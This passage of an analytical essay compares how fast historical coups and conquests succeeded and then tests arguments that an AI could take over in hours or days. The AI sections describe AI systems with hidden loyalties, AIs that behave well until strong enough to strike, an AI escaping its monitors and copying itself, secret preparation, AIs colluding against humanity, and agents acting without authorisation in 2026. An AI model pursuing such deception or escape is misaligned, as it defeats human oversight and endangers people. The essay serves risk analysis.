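The attempt collapsed about 55 hours after the radio announcement. The military historian Danny Orbach summarises Singh's explanation in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). The plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's supporters persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and cancelled an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

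The plotters had also wasted their control of television. It showed *Swan Lake* repeatedly for about twelve hours on the first day, so officers could not learn from it who was winning. Kryuchkov let Yeltsin travel to Moscow because he still hoped for Yeltsin's support. Arresting Yeltsin at dawn might have changed the result, though nobody can know whether the troops would have obeyed later orders.

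### Objections to the coordination theory

In July 2016 Turkish plotters seized the state broadcaster and announced that they had taken power, but the coup failed. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke to the country by video call on another channel, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh blames poor execution, noting that the plotters made a newsreader read an anonymous statement instead of having a general appear in person. Orbach concludes that nobody can now silence every channel, and that crowds matter more than Singh thinks.

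Orbach also thinks Singh underrates ideology. In February 1936 junior officers occupied central Tokyo, and some senior generals were inclined to support them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Few officers would defy an emperor they considered divine. Singh could reply that the order worked by letting each general predict what the others would do, but it had that effect only because of what they already believed. Plotters therefore can't create the impression that they will win without drawing on existing beliefs. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* similarly suggests that a plotter's message may succeed only where soldiers have already turned against the government.

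### Why coups are quick and what they leave undone

Coup plotters often start with soldiers in or near the capital, whereas Kitchener spent almost two and a half years bringing an army to Omdurman. The state has already built the weapons, railways and tax offices the plotters need. They only have to get people to obey them instead of the government, and that change can happen about as fast as news travels. Pizarro similarly made use of existing obedience when he captured Atahualpa and gave orders through him.

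The same shortcut limits the winners of a coup to one state and whatever power it already had. It also requires insiders whom others are used to obeying, and foreigners can rarely supply them.

If the army splits, a coup can become a war. Part of Spain's army rose against the government in July 1936 but failed to take Madrid or Barcelona, and the rebels needed almost three years to win. Resistance can also come later. Myanmar's army detained the country's elected leaders in the early hours of 1 February 2021 and was still fighting a civil war years afterwards. Powell and Thyne found that most coup attempts are bloodless, though many have sparked civil wars. They count a coup as successful if the new government survives for a week, but such a government may still be far from decisive control.

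### Position rather than intelligence

The best evidence that success in a coup depends on position comes from Albrecht and colleagues, who compared officers in the political elite, such as defence ministers and heads of the armed forces, with all other officers. The elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and the others in 29%. Singh thinks senior officers do better because their contacts and authority make a claim of victory believable. Sutton suggests they may command more troops. In both explanations the advantage comes from the officers' jobs, and the figures are not evidence that they were cleverer than the officers who failed.

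Niger had a successful coup in 2023 and a failed one in 2026. In July 2023 the presidential guard, commanded by General Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained President Mohamed Bazoum. When soldiers announced the takeover that night, it was unclear whether the rest of the military supported them, as GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth* reported at the time. The army command declared its support the next day, saying it wanted to avoid fighting between units. In August 2026 a group of young soldiers attacked Tchiani's own government in a mutiny that lasted about a day. State television went off air for just over an hour, but the presidential guard held the palace and retook an air base with Russian help, according to *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026).

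Judgement still matters once a plotter has the right position. The Soviet plotters controlled the army, the police and the KGB, but lost largely through hesitation and poor presentation. A more capable planner in their place might have won. Without a government post or command of troops, however, the same planner would first have had to recruit people who had them.

### Replacing the plotters' human supporters with AI

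Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers stay loyal to the government and expect other soldiers to do the same. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let one person, or a small group, seize power without persuading soldiers at all. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They describe three dangers:

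- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. If the designers don't make clear that the law comes first, the robots might follow an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to the systems they design, including those that the army later buys.
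- **Exclusive access.** A few people who alone could use the most capable AI might hack the army's robots or secretly build a force of their own.

All the military routes except building a secret force require the armed forces to have widely deployed fully autonomous systems, which they have not yet done. The whole army would not need to be automated. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

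That condition brings back part of Singh's coordination problem. Robots loyal to a plotter would follow his orders regardless of who was likely to win, so he would not have to bluff them. But any human commanders with forces of their own would still have to decide whether to fight. Faced with a small robot force, they might give up within hours, or they might resist and start a civil war.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect armies to test such systems carefully before trusting them. But they think that war or competition with a rival could rush deployment, and that the testers might have weaker AI than the company they were checking. They also expect detection methods to improve, and in 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to hide such a loyalty in a prominent system. They argue that a group with a large lead in hacking could hack enough robots at once because it could find many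 weaknesses at the same time.

Competition between developers is a stronger safeguard. The report considers the risk much lower, though still serious, when several projects have similar capabilities, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do now. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

AI could even make coups harder. A frightened officer might change sides because he expected the plotters to win, but a robot that reliably refused illegal orders would not. It would be hard to decide what the robot should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. If every robot ran the same software, they could all make the same mistake at once.

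If the safeguards failed, seizing power could take little longer than sending an order. Developing and building the robots would still take years, but the state would do most of this work for its own reasons, just as Portugal had trained and armed the officers who overthrew its government. Holding power might also become easier. Strikes and civil disobedience can bring down a new regime, but they would be much less effective if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs.

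These coups would put a person in power, at least at first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that someone might unwittingly use AI systems that only pretend to share their aims, and that the systems might later seize power for themselves. An AI with such plans would have good reason to help an ambitious official or executive, who would already have the authority it lacked.

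## What set the pace, tested against conquests that failed

The plotters in Lisbon took power in less than a day, while the East India Company needed decades to control India. The table below compares the cases and lists the main factor that set the pace of each. Some entries are judgement calls. For example, Standard Oil and Google never took anything by force, so their "seizure" time is how long they took to dominate a market.

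| Case | Edge | Preparation | Seizure | Consolidation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans and Neanderthals | Disputed: numbers, knowledge or intelligence | None | Roughly 1,400 to 5,400 years of overlap | Part of the same process | Population growth |
| Spain in Mexico | Steel, horses, ships | 18 months | 16 months | About 20 years | Winning allies, waiting for ships |
| Spain in Peru | The same, plus lessons from Mexico | 3 years 4 months | 1 year | Almost 39 years | Few Spaniards, then revolt |
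| Portuguese ports in Asia | Warships and heavy cannon | About 1 year | 8 years for three ports | Over a century on the coast, never inland | Manpower |
| East India Company | Finance, army organisation, sea power | No overall plan | 7 to 8 years for Bengal | Another 53 years for India | Revenue, caution in London |
| Britain in Sudan | Modern guns, railways | Almost 2½ years | 1 day | 14 months | Transport |
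| Prussia against France | Organisation | About 10 years | 6½ weeks | Almost 5 months | Army reform |
| Germany against France | Organisation | 4½ years | 6 weeks | Lost control in 1944 | Building a new kind of army |
| Coalition against Iraq | Technology and skill | 5½ months | 6 weeks, including bombing | Not attempted | Transport |
| American nuclear monopoly | Atomic bomb | About 4 years | Not attempted | Not attempted | Production, willingness |
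| Standard Oil | Scale, railway rebates | About 2 years | About 8 years | About 30 years, until the break-up | Capital, then the courts |
| Google | Better search results | Under 1 year | 10 years to reach 60% | Continuing | Users switching one by one |
| Portuguese coup | Positions inside the army | 7 months | Under 18 hours | 19 months | Other soldiers' loyalty |

The modern armies in the table needed at most seven weeks to defeat a state's main forces, after preparing for between five months and ten years. Part of this contrast comes from the definitions, since an attacker who prepares thoroughly can delay the first open move until victory is close. The attackers who seized a whole state most quickly, in Portugal, also had the least to build or move.

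### The recurring limits

Seven limits come up repeatedly:

- Transport is the work of moving people, weapons and supplies, such as Kitchener's railway across the desert.
- Production means making the weapons and equipment, or raising the money for them. It kept the American stockpile small until 1948.
- Manpower includes allies and hired soldiers as well as the attacker's own people, and an attacker needs it to govern as well as to fight.
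- Knowledge of the opponent covers who holds power, how they fight and who might change sides.
- Copying by rivals is how soon opponents get the same weapons and methods, or find an answer to them.
- Consolidation is a limit as well as a phase, because the defeated may keep resisting.
- Willingness is whether the attacker's own leaders want to continue. The Company's directors did not for most of the years between 1805 and 1817.

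It is hard to tell from a successful conquest which of these limits could have stopped it. Attackers with a similar advantage failed in Chile, China, Ethiopia and the Soviet Union.

### Spaniards against the Mapuche

The Spaniards who invaded Chile had the same weapons as Pizarro's men and some of the same leaders. Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's partner, led the first expedition, which fought the Mapuche in 1536. Pedro de Valdivia, one of Pizarro's officers, founded Santiago in 1541 and then pushed south into the main Mapuche lands. The Mapuche at first fought in huge formations, partly because war was a ritual for them. Disi Pavlic's *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited* puts their losses in an early battle at Andalién in 1550 at 3,000 men.

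The Mapuche then changed how they fought. Lautaro, whom the Spaniards had captured as a boy, worked in Valdivia's stables before escaping. In 1553 he led the army that killed Valdivia and destroyed his force. Over the following decades the Mapuche split their armies into small squadrons that attacked in turn. They built their own forts and smuggled men into Spanish forts under loads of hay. To save their crops from Spanish raids, they planted small fields in remote valleys and replaced maize with wheat, which they could harvest sooner. Horses ran wild and multiplied in southern Chile, and the Mapuche tamed and traded them. The Museo Chileno de Arte Precolombino counts the horse among their best weapons.

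In December 1598 a Mapuche raiding party found another governor asleep in an unguarded camp and killed him. The uprising that followed cost Spain more than half its settlements in Chile. In 1600 the Crown agreed to pay 82,500 pesos a year for three years to restore control. By 1606 the payment was 293,000 pesos a year, and it stayed there for the rest of the century. The money supported the only permanent army in Spanish America, which mostly defended a frontier along the Bío-Bío river. Spain recognised the Mapuche as sovereign in 1641, and they remained independent until Chile and Argentina conquered them in 1883.

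One common explanation is that the Mapuche had no emperor to capture. *Reflections on Araucanian/Mapuche Resilience, Independence, and Ethnomorphosis in Colonial (and Present-Day) Chile* (Dillehay, 2016) describes a network of regional groups that chose war leaders but never had a capital or a central government. Dillehay quotes the historian Robert Padden, who thought the Mapuche had centralised enough to resist but not enough for the Spaniards to take over their system. According to Country Studies' *Precolumbian Civilizations*, the Incas had also failed to conquer them in 1460 and 1491.

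Disi Pavlic objects that many other societies without a central ruler fell to Spain. He gives more weight to the change in tactics and to the Spaniards' difficulty in telling fighters from everyone else. The Spaniards had relied on friendly Mapuche for information, but they also enslaved and killed people who were not fighting them. After 1598 most of their local helpers deserted or were killed by other Mapuche. The Spaniards then had nobody to negotiate with and no reliable way to find the enemy.

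The Mapuche case is also relevant to Kokotajlo and Barnett's disagreement about disease. By one estimate, epidemics killed up to 80% of the Mapuche, close to the losses in Mexico and Peru, yet they still drove the Spaniards out. A society can therefore lose most of its people over several decades and still be able to organise a defence. But the war is evidence against Kokotajlo's view too, because the Spaniards lost despite having steel, horses, guns, native allies and the help of an epidemic.

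The Mapuche had 48 years to learn, from the battle of Andalién to the uprising of 1598, while the Mexica had about fifteen months, from their own uprising to the fall of Tenochtitlan.

### Portuguese against Ming fleets

In 1521, a decade after taking Malacca, the Portuguese fought the navy of Ming China. Portuguese traders had built a fort near Guangzhou without permission and refused to leave when officials ordered them out. The Ming commander, Wang Hong, blockaded five Portuguese ships with about fifty of his own, but the Portuguese guns had a longer range and kept his men from boarding. He besieged the Portuguese for months and then sent burning ships against them. In September three of the five Portuguese ships escaped.

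Another Portuguese fleet arrived in 1522. The China Project's *Battle of Tunmen* puts the Ming force at 80 vessels, while other accounts give fewer than forty. This time Chinese cannon did serious damage, and the Portuguese lost two of their six ships. *The Age of Gunpowder* (Bryan, 2016) reports that the historian Tonio Andrade thinks it highly likely that Wang Hong had acquired Western-style guns within the year. Wang Hong had reportedly met some Chinese who had lived in Portugal, and persuaded them to cast guns for him.

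The Ming certainly copied Portuguese guns after the battle, in which they captured about twenty, and had finished their first copies by 1524. The results of the fighting in 1522 are weaker evidence that they had already copied them by then, because the second fleet had come to trade, carried few heavy guns and had lost many of its crew on the voyage to Malacca. Its commander also wanted peace and at first forbade his men to return fire.

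Neither Portuguese fleet was trying to conquer China, but the naval advantage that had won Portugal a city-state was not enough to force a way into a large empire's port. The Ming could have built more ships even after a heavy defeat at sea, while Portuguese reinforcements had to come from Malacca or beyond. The Portuguese settled in Macau in 1557, after bribing a local official and agreeing to pay customs duties.

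### Italy at Adwa

Italy had an industrial lead over Ethiopia much like Britain's over the Mahdists. It held Eritrea, on the Red Sea, and claimed that an 1889 treaty had made Ethiopia its protectorate. Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, denied this and bought many rifles and cannon, mainly through French traders. Italy had also supplied some of his rifles while it still considered him an ally.

On 1 March 1896 the Italian general Oreste Baratieri advanced on Emperor Menelik's Ethiopian army near Adwa with about 17,000 men. Menelik had around 100,000, most of them with rifles. Both armies were running out of food, and Menelik's might soon have had to disperse. Baratieri had considered retreating, but Italy's prime minister, Francesco Crispi, was demanding a victory. The Italian brigades marched by night with a poor map and lost contact with each other in the hills. The Ethiopians defeated them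 separately, and Baratieri lost more than half his men that day. In October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

The Ethiopians' rifles alone may not have decided the battle of Adwa, because they also had far more men and Baratieri's army blundered. But the rifles made those blunders much deadlier, which fits Biddle's argument about skill and technology. At Omdurman two years later, an exposed brigade of Kitchener's army survived partly because its attackers had worse weapons. Kitchener had also waited for his railway before fighting, while Baratieri attacked when he could no longer feed his army where it was.

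Italy invaded Ethiopia again in October 1935, with aircraft, poison gas and several hundred thousand men. It took the capital in seven months and lost the country to British and Ethiopian forces in 1941. By 1935 Italy had weapons that Ethiopia could not buy in useful quantities.

### Germany in the Soviet Union

On 22 June 1941 Germany attacked the Soviet Union with about three million men, using the methods that had defeated France a year earlier. Its planners expected to destroy the Soviet army near the frontier and win within a few months. The opening battles went better for Germany than those in France had. By the middle of July German tanks had reached Smolensk, about 400 miles from the border.

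France had signed an armistice on the forty-fourth day of the German campaign there. At the same point in the Soviet campaign, the Germans were still about 200 miles from Moscow and running short of supplies. Their trucks could supply an army only up to about 300 miles from its depots. Soviet railways used a wider gauge, so engineers had to move the rails closer together before German trains could run on them.

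The Germans had also badly underestimated their opponent. In August the German army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, wrote that they had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. The Soviet Union lost more than three million soldiers in 1941, but it kept raising new armies. It also moved about 1,500 large factories east, out of German reach. In early December it counterattacked outside Moscow and drove the Germans back.

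Distance, supply problems and Soviet reserves all hindered the Germans, and historians still argue about whether they could have taken Moscow by advancing directly on it in August 1941. Even if they had, the Soviet government might have kept fighting from further east, just as France kept fighting after its emperor was captured in 1870. The advantage that defeated France in six weeks in 1940 was therefore too small to defeat a country with more room to retreat and more men to replace its losses.

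### How famous victories bias the estimate

The wars in Chile and China are counterexamples to Kokotajlo's claim that he had not cherry-picked his three conquerors. He argued that the conquistadors' few successes did not come with a long list of failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that there was no second Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. But other Spanish expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, took about 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539. The expedition conquered nothing, and he died on the way, as did about half his men.

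His main claim is only that small forces occasionally take over large regions quickly, so these failures do not refute it. They do matter for estimating how often such takeovers happen and how long a typical attempt takes.

Leaving out failures makes conquest look faster as well as more likely. Suppose ten groups with a similar advantage each attempt a conquest. Four succeed, after one, two, three and thirty years, and the other six fail. If people remember only the three quick victories, the median conquest seems to take two years. Across all ten attempts there is no median time to success, because more than half never succeed.

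Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, used a list that includes defeats. It covers 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was much stronger. He measured strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have other commitments, and required that it still be at least five times the weaker side's. The stronger side won 71.5% of the wars, but its record got worse over time:

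| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

This measure ignores technology and skill, so Cortés's expedition on its own would have counted as the weaker side in Mexico. The list also leaves out states that gave in without a war, and including them would improve the stronger side's record. Even so, a side with a fivefold lead in numbers had more than a one-in-four chance of defeat.

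The decline may have largely political causes. *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (MacDonald 2013) challenges explanations based on how the two sides fought. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research centre in Maryland, MacDonald found that colonial governments were significantly more likely to lose to rebels after 1918, and argued that colonial rule had lost its international legitimacy. The choice of period can therefore also bias an estimate, since conquerors in the sixteenth century did not have to worry that distant powers would condemn them and arm their opponents.

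This problem is smaller for coups, because political scientists have listed the failures along with the successes. The four failed conquests described above came from a deliberate search for failures, so they cannot show how often attackers fail. They are more useful for checking which limits can defeat an attacker with a similar advantage.

### Which limits faster thinking would shorten

Faster thinking would help most with planning, interpreting information and giving orders. Instant communication would remove most of the East India Company's long wait for answers from London. A better analyst might have noticed that Germany was undercounting Soviet divisions, or that Baratieri's map was wrong. But these advantages would only partly improve knowledge of the opponent, because someone still has to observe what nobody has recorded. The Spaniards in Chile lost the people who had been doing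 this for them.

Once the attacker had settled on a plan, thinking faster would do little to shorten the time needed for transport and production. A ship would take just as long to cross the ocean, and a reactor would still need time to make plutonium, though better scheduling could remove idle time between tasks. Thinking faster would also do little to speed up the growth of manpower where that depends on raising or training people, or on building machines to replace them.

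Copying and consolidation depend mainly on the defender. An attacker can try to keep its weapons secret or treat the defeated well, but it can't decide how soon they will learn to copy those weapons or whether they will rebel. Winning allies depends partly on other groups, as it did for Cortés around Tenochtitlan. The defender can also shorten a takeover, as Portugal's tank crews did when they refused to fire.

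An attacker may also lose its edge if its opponents copy or counter its methods before it wins. The Spaniards won quickly enough in Mexico but not in Chile. Speeding up the parts of a conquest that depend on thinking could therefore change who wins, even if it saved only a few months.

Willingness does not fit neatly into this division. The Company's directors would have objected to the cost of its wars just as much if they had thought a hundred times faster. An attacker determined from the start to take control would avoid the delay those objections caused, however fast it thought.

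### The physical floor

A simple formula shows how much time faster thinking can save:

T = P + C/s

T is the total time. P is physical time, when the plan is held up by things such as travel, construction or the effects of a siege. C is the time when it is held up by the attacker's own thinking or communication, measured at ordinary human speed, and s is how many times faster than that the attacker does both. Time spent waiting for other people to decide belongs in P, because the attacker's speed does not change it.

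Suppose a hypothetical campaign takes 30 months, with 24 spent on physical tasks and 6 on thinking and communication. An attacker who thinks and communicates twice as fast would finish in 24 + 6/2 = 27 months. At ten times the speed, the campaign would take 24.6 months. At a million times the speed, the 6 months would shrink to about 16 seconds, but the physical tasks would still take 24 months. This is the plan's physical floor, the time it would take if thinking and communication were instant. Faster thinking and communication could therefore make this campaign at most 1.25 times as fast.

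Computer scientists know the same relation as Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a program can't save more time than that part originally took. Speeding up only thinking and communication could shorten the 30-month campaign to one day only if they had taken about 99.9% of the original time.

Real campaigns are hard to divide this way. Kitchener's desert railway took about 25 weeks to build, and would have taken eleven at the builders' best daily pace. Better planning might have saved some of the other fourteen weeks, but fighting, heat and moving supplies took up part of that time. Thinking and physical work also often overlap. A general who plans the next battle while his army marches saves no time by planning faster, so that planning should not count towards C.

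### Choosing a plan with less physical work

The main objection to this argument is that it assumes the plan is fixed. A better planner might find a plan that needs less building and travel, or one that uses means already in place. Pizarro captured an emperor instead of fighting his way through the empire, Clive conspired with an enemy general, and coup plotters use the state's existing army.

Faster thinking can also change which plan is best. Suppose the attacker in the invented campaign has an alternative that needs only 3 months of physical work but 40 months of thinking, perhaps because it depends on studying thousands of officials and persuading a few of them:

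| Speed-up | Plan with 24 physical months | Plan with 3 physical months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 43 months |
| 2 times | 27 months | 23 months |
| 10 times | 24.6 months | 7 months |
| 100 times | 24.1 months | 3.4 months |
| Unlimited | 24 months | 3 months |

At human speed the first plan is quicker, so human conquerors would tend to choose it. An attacker that thought only twice as fast would do better with the second. People designed historical campaigns around their own limits, so those campaigns may have involved more physical work than a much faster thinker would need.

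Kokotajlo went further, suggesting that an AI might need no new physical technology at all. It could rely on hacking, persuasion, and better software for existing drones and missile defences. If enough of the necessary machines already existed and the AI could gain control of them, physical work would add very little time to a takeover.

This objection defeats any argument that a takeover must take months simply because past conquests did, but it doesn't show that a plan taking only hours exists. An attacker can choose only among the plans its situation allows. The Spaniards in Chile could not repeat the capture of Atahualpa because the Mapuche had no equivalent ruler to capture. A plan that relies on someone else's means also depends on other people's choices, and the Soviet coup of 1991 failed partly because people the plotters relied on did not cooperate.

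A quicker plan may also be more likely to fail. Germany planned for a short war in 1941 partly because it was poorly equipped to win a long one, and it had prepared little for fighting through the winter. An attacker that could wait might prefer a slower plan with better odds, unless it expected a rival to catch up or the defenders to discover it in the meantime.

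## The argument for AI takeover in hours or days

Faster thinking would not have shortened a campaign like Kitchener's much, but it might help an attacker find a plan that needs far less physical work. Several writers think a sufficiently advanced AI could find such a plan and carry it out within hours or days. Some of their estimates are for how long the AI would take to become superintelligent and others are for how long its attack would last, so they are easy to misread.

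### Who expects such speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that in a fast takeoff, one lasting minutes to days, "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." His own takeover scenario is less abrupt than this suggests, because the AI improves itself, prepares in secret and spreads its weapons around the world before it strikes openly. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, also describes a fast takeoff as a dramatic increase in ability over "perhaps days or even hours".

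Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has come closest to claiming that the whole process could take only hours or days. In a 2008 essay, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he imagined an AI that designs microscopic machines and gets people to assemble the first ones from parts it orders from commercial laboratories. He guessed that these steps might take "on the order of a week" once the AI could work out how proteins fold.

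Later that year Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question in a long series of blog posts. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve so quickly that it left everyone else far behind in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's view to the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention helped people make the next and industrialisation had no single date.

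Hanson had suggested that machine intelligence might make the world economy double every few weeks or months. But he doubted that one project could outgrow all the others, because useful ideas come from many places and spread. The two men therefore disagreed as much about how readily ideas would spread between projects as about how fast change would come.

Yudkowsky later described an even faster attack in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as if everyone on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". This describes how the conflict would end, but the AI could have spent years preparing for it.

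In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, the killing takes hours but follows more than two years of construction. The AI becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027 and waits until 2030 to attack. By then it has built so many factories that people are in its way, as Kaveh (2026) points out in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. It then uses hidden biological weapons, and "most are dead within hours" (quoted by Wennerberg, 2026, in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*).

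Other forecasts give only a date for a takeover, not how long it would take. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that AIs could potentially take over within six to twelve months.

### Whether the best-known book depends on speed

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. MIRI reports that its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

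*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic sets to work on mathematical problems overnight. After one hour, according to SuperSummary's guide to the book, Sable is thinking in a new internal language, and Galvanic's monitoring systems can no longer reliably detect thoughts of escape.

The rest of the story is much slower. Sable escapes, makes copies of itself, steals money and recruits people. It still depends on human industry, so it releases a disease that leaves most people alive but makes them rely on AI and robots to replace lost workers. It develops technology that lets it manage without humans only later. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from among the plausible ones.

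If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you pick this setup?* suggests that people could lose control suddenly. It describes a hypothetical ordinary Tuesday on which AIs acting together first become able to take control from humanity if they tried. Companies might have spent years giving AI systems the necessary access, and it could become enough without anyone noticing.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) also describes change over months. AI agents went from automating hours-long programming tasks in 2025 to hacking at the level of a national government by March 2026, according to its account. The book's conclusion therefore does not depend on a takeover in days, although the book treats one as possible.

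Critics reply that speed affects the odds of a takeover more than MIRI admits. One commenter on MIRI's essay *The Problem* objected that it "effectively leans on very fast takeoff speeds". Another estimated that a three-year period with AI of roughly human ability would make a takeover about three times less likely. Yudkowsky answered by comparing AI to a dragon growing up in a city. He argued that people can study the dragon safely only while it is too weak to burn the city down, so they must guess how it will behave once it is strong enough. He said the problem would be the same if the dragon matured "in a decade instead of a day".

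The editor Clara Collier made a similar objection to the book. In her review, *More Was Possible*, she found its premises poorly explained. In an exchange under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to that review, she said there was a strong argument that "we might be fine because AI progress will be gradual", and that the book did not adequately address it.

Yudkowsky's dragon shows that gradual progress would not make people safe, but not that extra time would be useless. The Mapuche, for example, lost their first big battles against Spain and won later because they had decades to learn.

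### What would have to be true

An AI that began without armies, factories or political office could gain lasting control of the world in days only if several premises all held. Each would remove something that slowed human attackers:

| Premise | Historical limit |
|---|---|
| The AI's ability rises very quickly | Years spent building an edge, such as Prussia's army reforms |
| The AI can copy itself widely | Manpower |
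| Defenders notice too late or cannot respond | Resistance, and rivals who copy or counter the attacker's methods |
| The AI quickly turns thinking into physical power | Production and transport |
| The AI keeps control without human labour | Consolidation and manpower |

The argument requires all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones above it were, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Yudkowsky has warned against relying on this kind of multiplication, because people tend to set the probability of each step too low and overlook other routes to the same result. For instance, an AI that kept human workers would not need the last premise, but it would have to get those people to work for it, which might take longer.

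### How quickly ability could rise

Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. As the team added uranium and graphite, the chain reaction kept dying out, until a slightly larger pile made it double about every two minutes. Suppose that each improvement to an AI leads on average to *k* further improvements. If *k* is below 1, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, including itself, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. If *k* is above 1, the process continues until something else stops it.

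The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction explains how a small change in AI research could have a huge effect, but it leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. Neutrons cause new fissions in a fraction of a second. If an AI needed a month of experiments and training to double its ability, it would take ten months to become about a thousand times as capable.

AI can now do some kinds of thinking very quickly. In September 2026 about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month. One agent would have to work continuously for about 100 years to do the same amount of work. The 88 hours exclude the time OpenAI spent developing the model, and may also exclude other people's work. *anaguma's Shortform* relays an account by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster,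 who had worked on the problem for a year with a colleague and several AI tools, and was concerned that OpenAI might have trained its model on their sessions with those tools. OpenAI denies having seen their work.

Mathematics suits this kind of speed because a computer can check a proof without an experiment, whereas AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

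AI research may still accelerate quickly. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, cites a November assessment of research at Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. He concludes that AI is speeding up AI research sooner than the scenario *AI 2027* predicted, and that superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028. But the comparison he relies on matches late 2026 to about March 2027 in that scenario, which reaches superintelligence roughly nine months later. So even one of the most aggressive detailed forecasts has AI ability rising over months.

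A believer in faster growth can reply that an AI might find a much better algorithm that runs on its existing chips and needs little new training. Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution that a modest change in design can make an enormous difference, because our brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet only humans developed science. A sudden jump is therefore possible, but the comparison doesn't show how long an AI would take to find the right change.

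### Copies in place of soldiers

Pizarro began with 168 men and waited months at Cajamarca for about 150 more. An AI could get reinforcements far faster by copying itself. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. It argues that AI can achieve "in minutes" the population growth that takes humans hundreds of years.

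Simple programs have already spread this quickly. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a self-copying program, at first doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds. It infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, before anyone could organise a response.

But Slammer was only 376 bytes long. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would be almost three billion times as large. Sending it would take more than two hours over a one-gigabit connection, or 80 seconds over a hundred-gigabit link between data centres. Hardware is a more serious limit, because ordinary computers can't run the most capable models and copying a model doesn't create new chips. An AI that took over a data centre would also have to displace the work already running there, which customers might notice.

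Hardware would limit the AI less if it found ways to run on fewer or cheaper chips. Even without that, the existing data centres could immediately give it a large workforce that needed no training and perhaps had no quarrels like the one between Pizarro and Almagro. Of the limits that past groups faced, AI most clearly escapes the shortage of people to do mental work, but the same cannot be said for physical work.

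### Whether defenders could respond in time

An AI's own developers would probably be among the defenders, so it could not rely on the kind of ignorance that hampered Moctezuma. To take over in days, it would therefore have to prepare in secret. Bostrom argues that it would behave well until it was strong enough to win. It could then choose when to attack, as Pizarro did at Cajamarca.

It seems plausible that an AI could hide what it does in software. In 2026 AI agents acted without authorisation on several occasions, and Yudkowsky and colleagues complain that the full extent took months to emerge. Physical preparation is harder to hide, because deliveries, hired workers and unusual electricity use could all expose a plan. Kaveh doubts that anyone could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack without being caught. He also criticises writers who treat the world as a chessboard, assuming that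 the better player always wins and that nobody needs to explain how.

The defenders might lose even if they were warned. Governments could spend days deciding whether to shut down data centres that hospitals and banks rely on. The AI's copies, like the Mapuche, would also have no capital or ruler to capture, so even a country with nuclear weapons might have no useful target.

But the copies would need electricity to run and communications to act together. Defenders could cut off both, though this would also do terrible harm to the defenders. An AI that attacked the power grid or the internet would risk disabling its own copies. Defenders would also have their own AI systems, since several companies have models of similar strength, but might not be able to trust them. If several AIs wanted more power than people would give them, they might make a deal with each other that harmed humanity.

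An AI that attacked by surprise could defeat a slow or divided response, especially if it needed only a few hours. A longer attack would give people more chances to pull out cables, isolate networks and warn each other.

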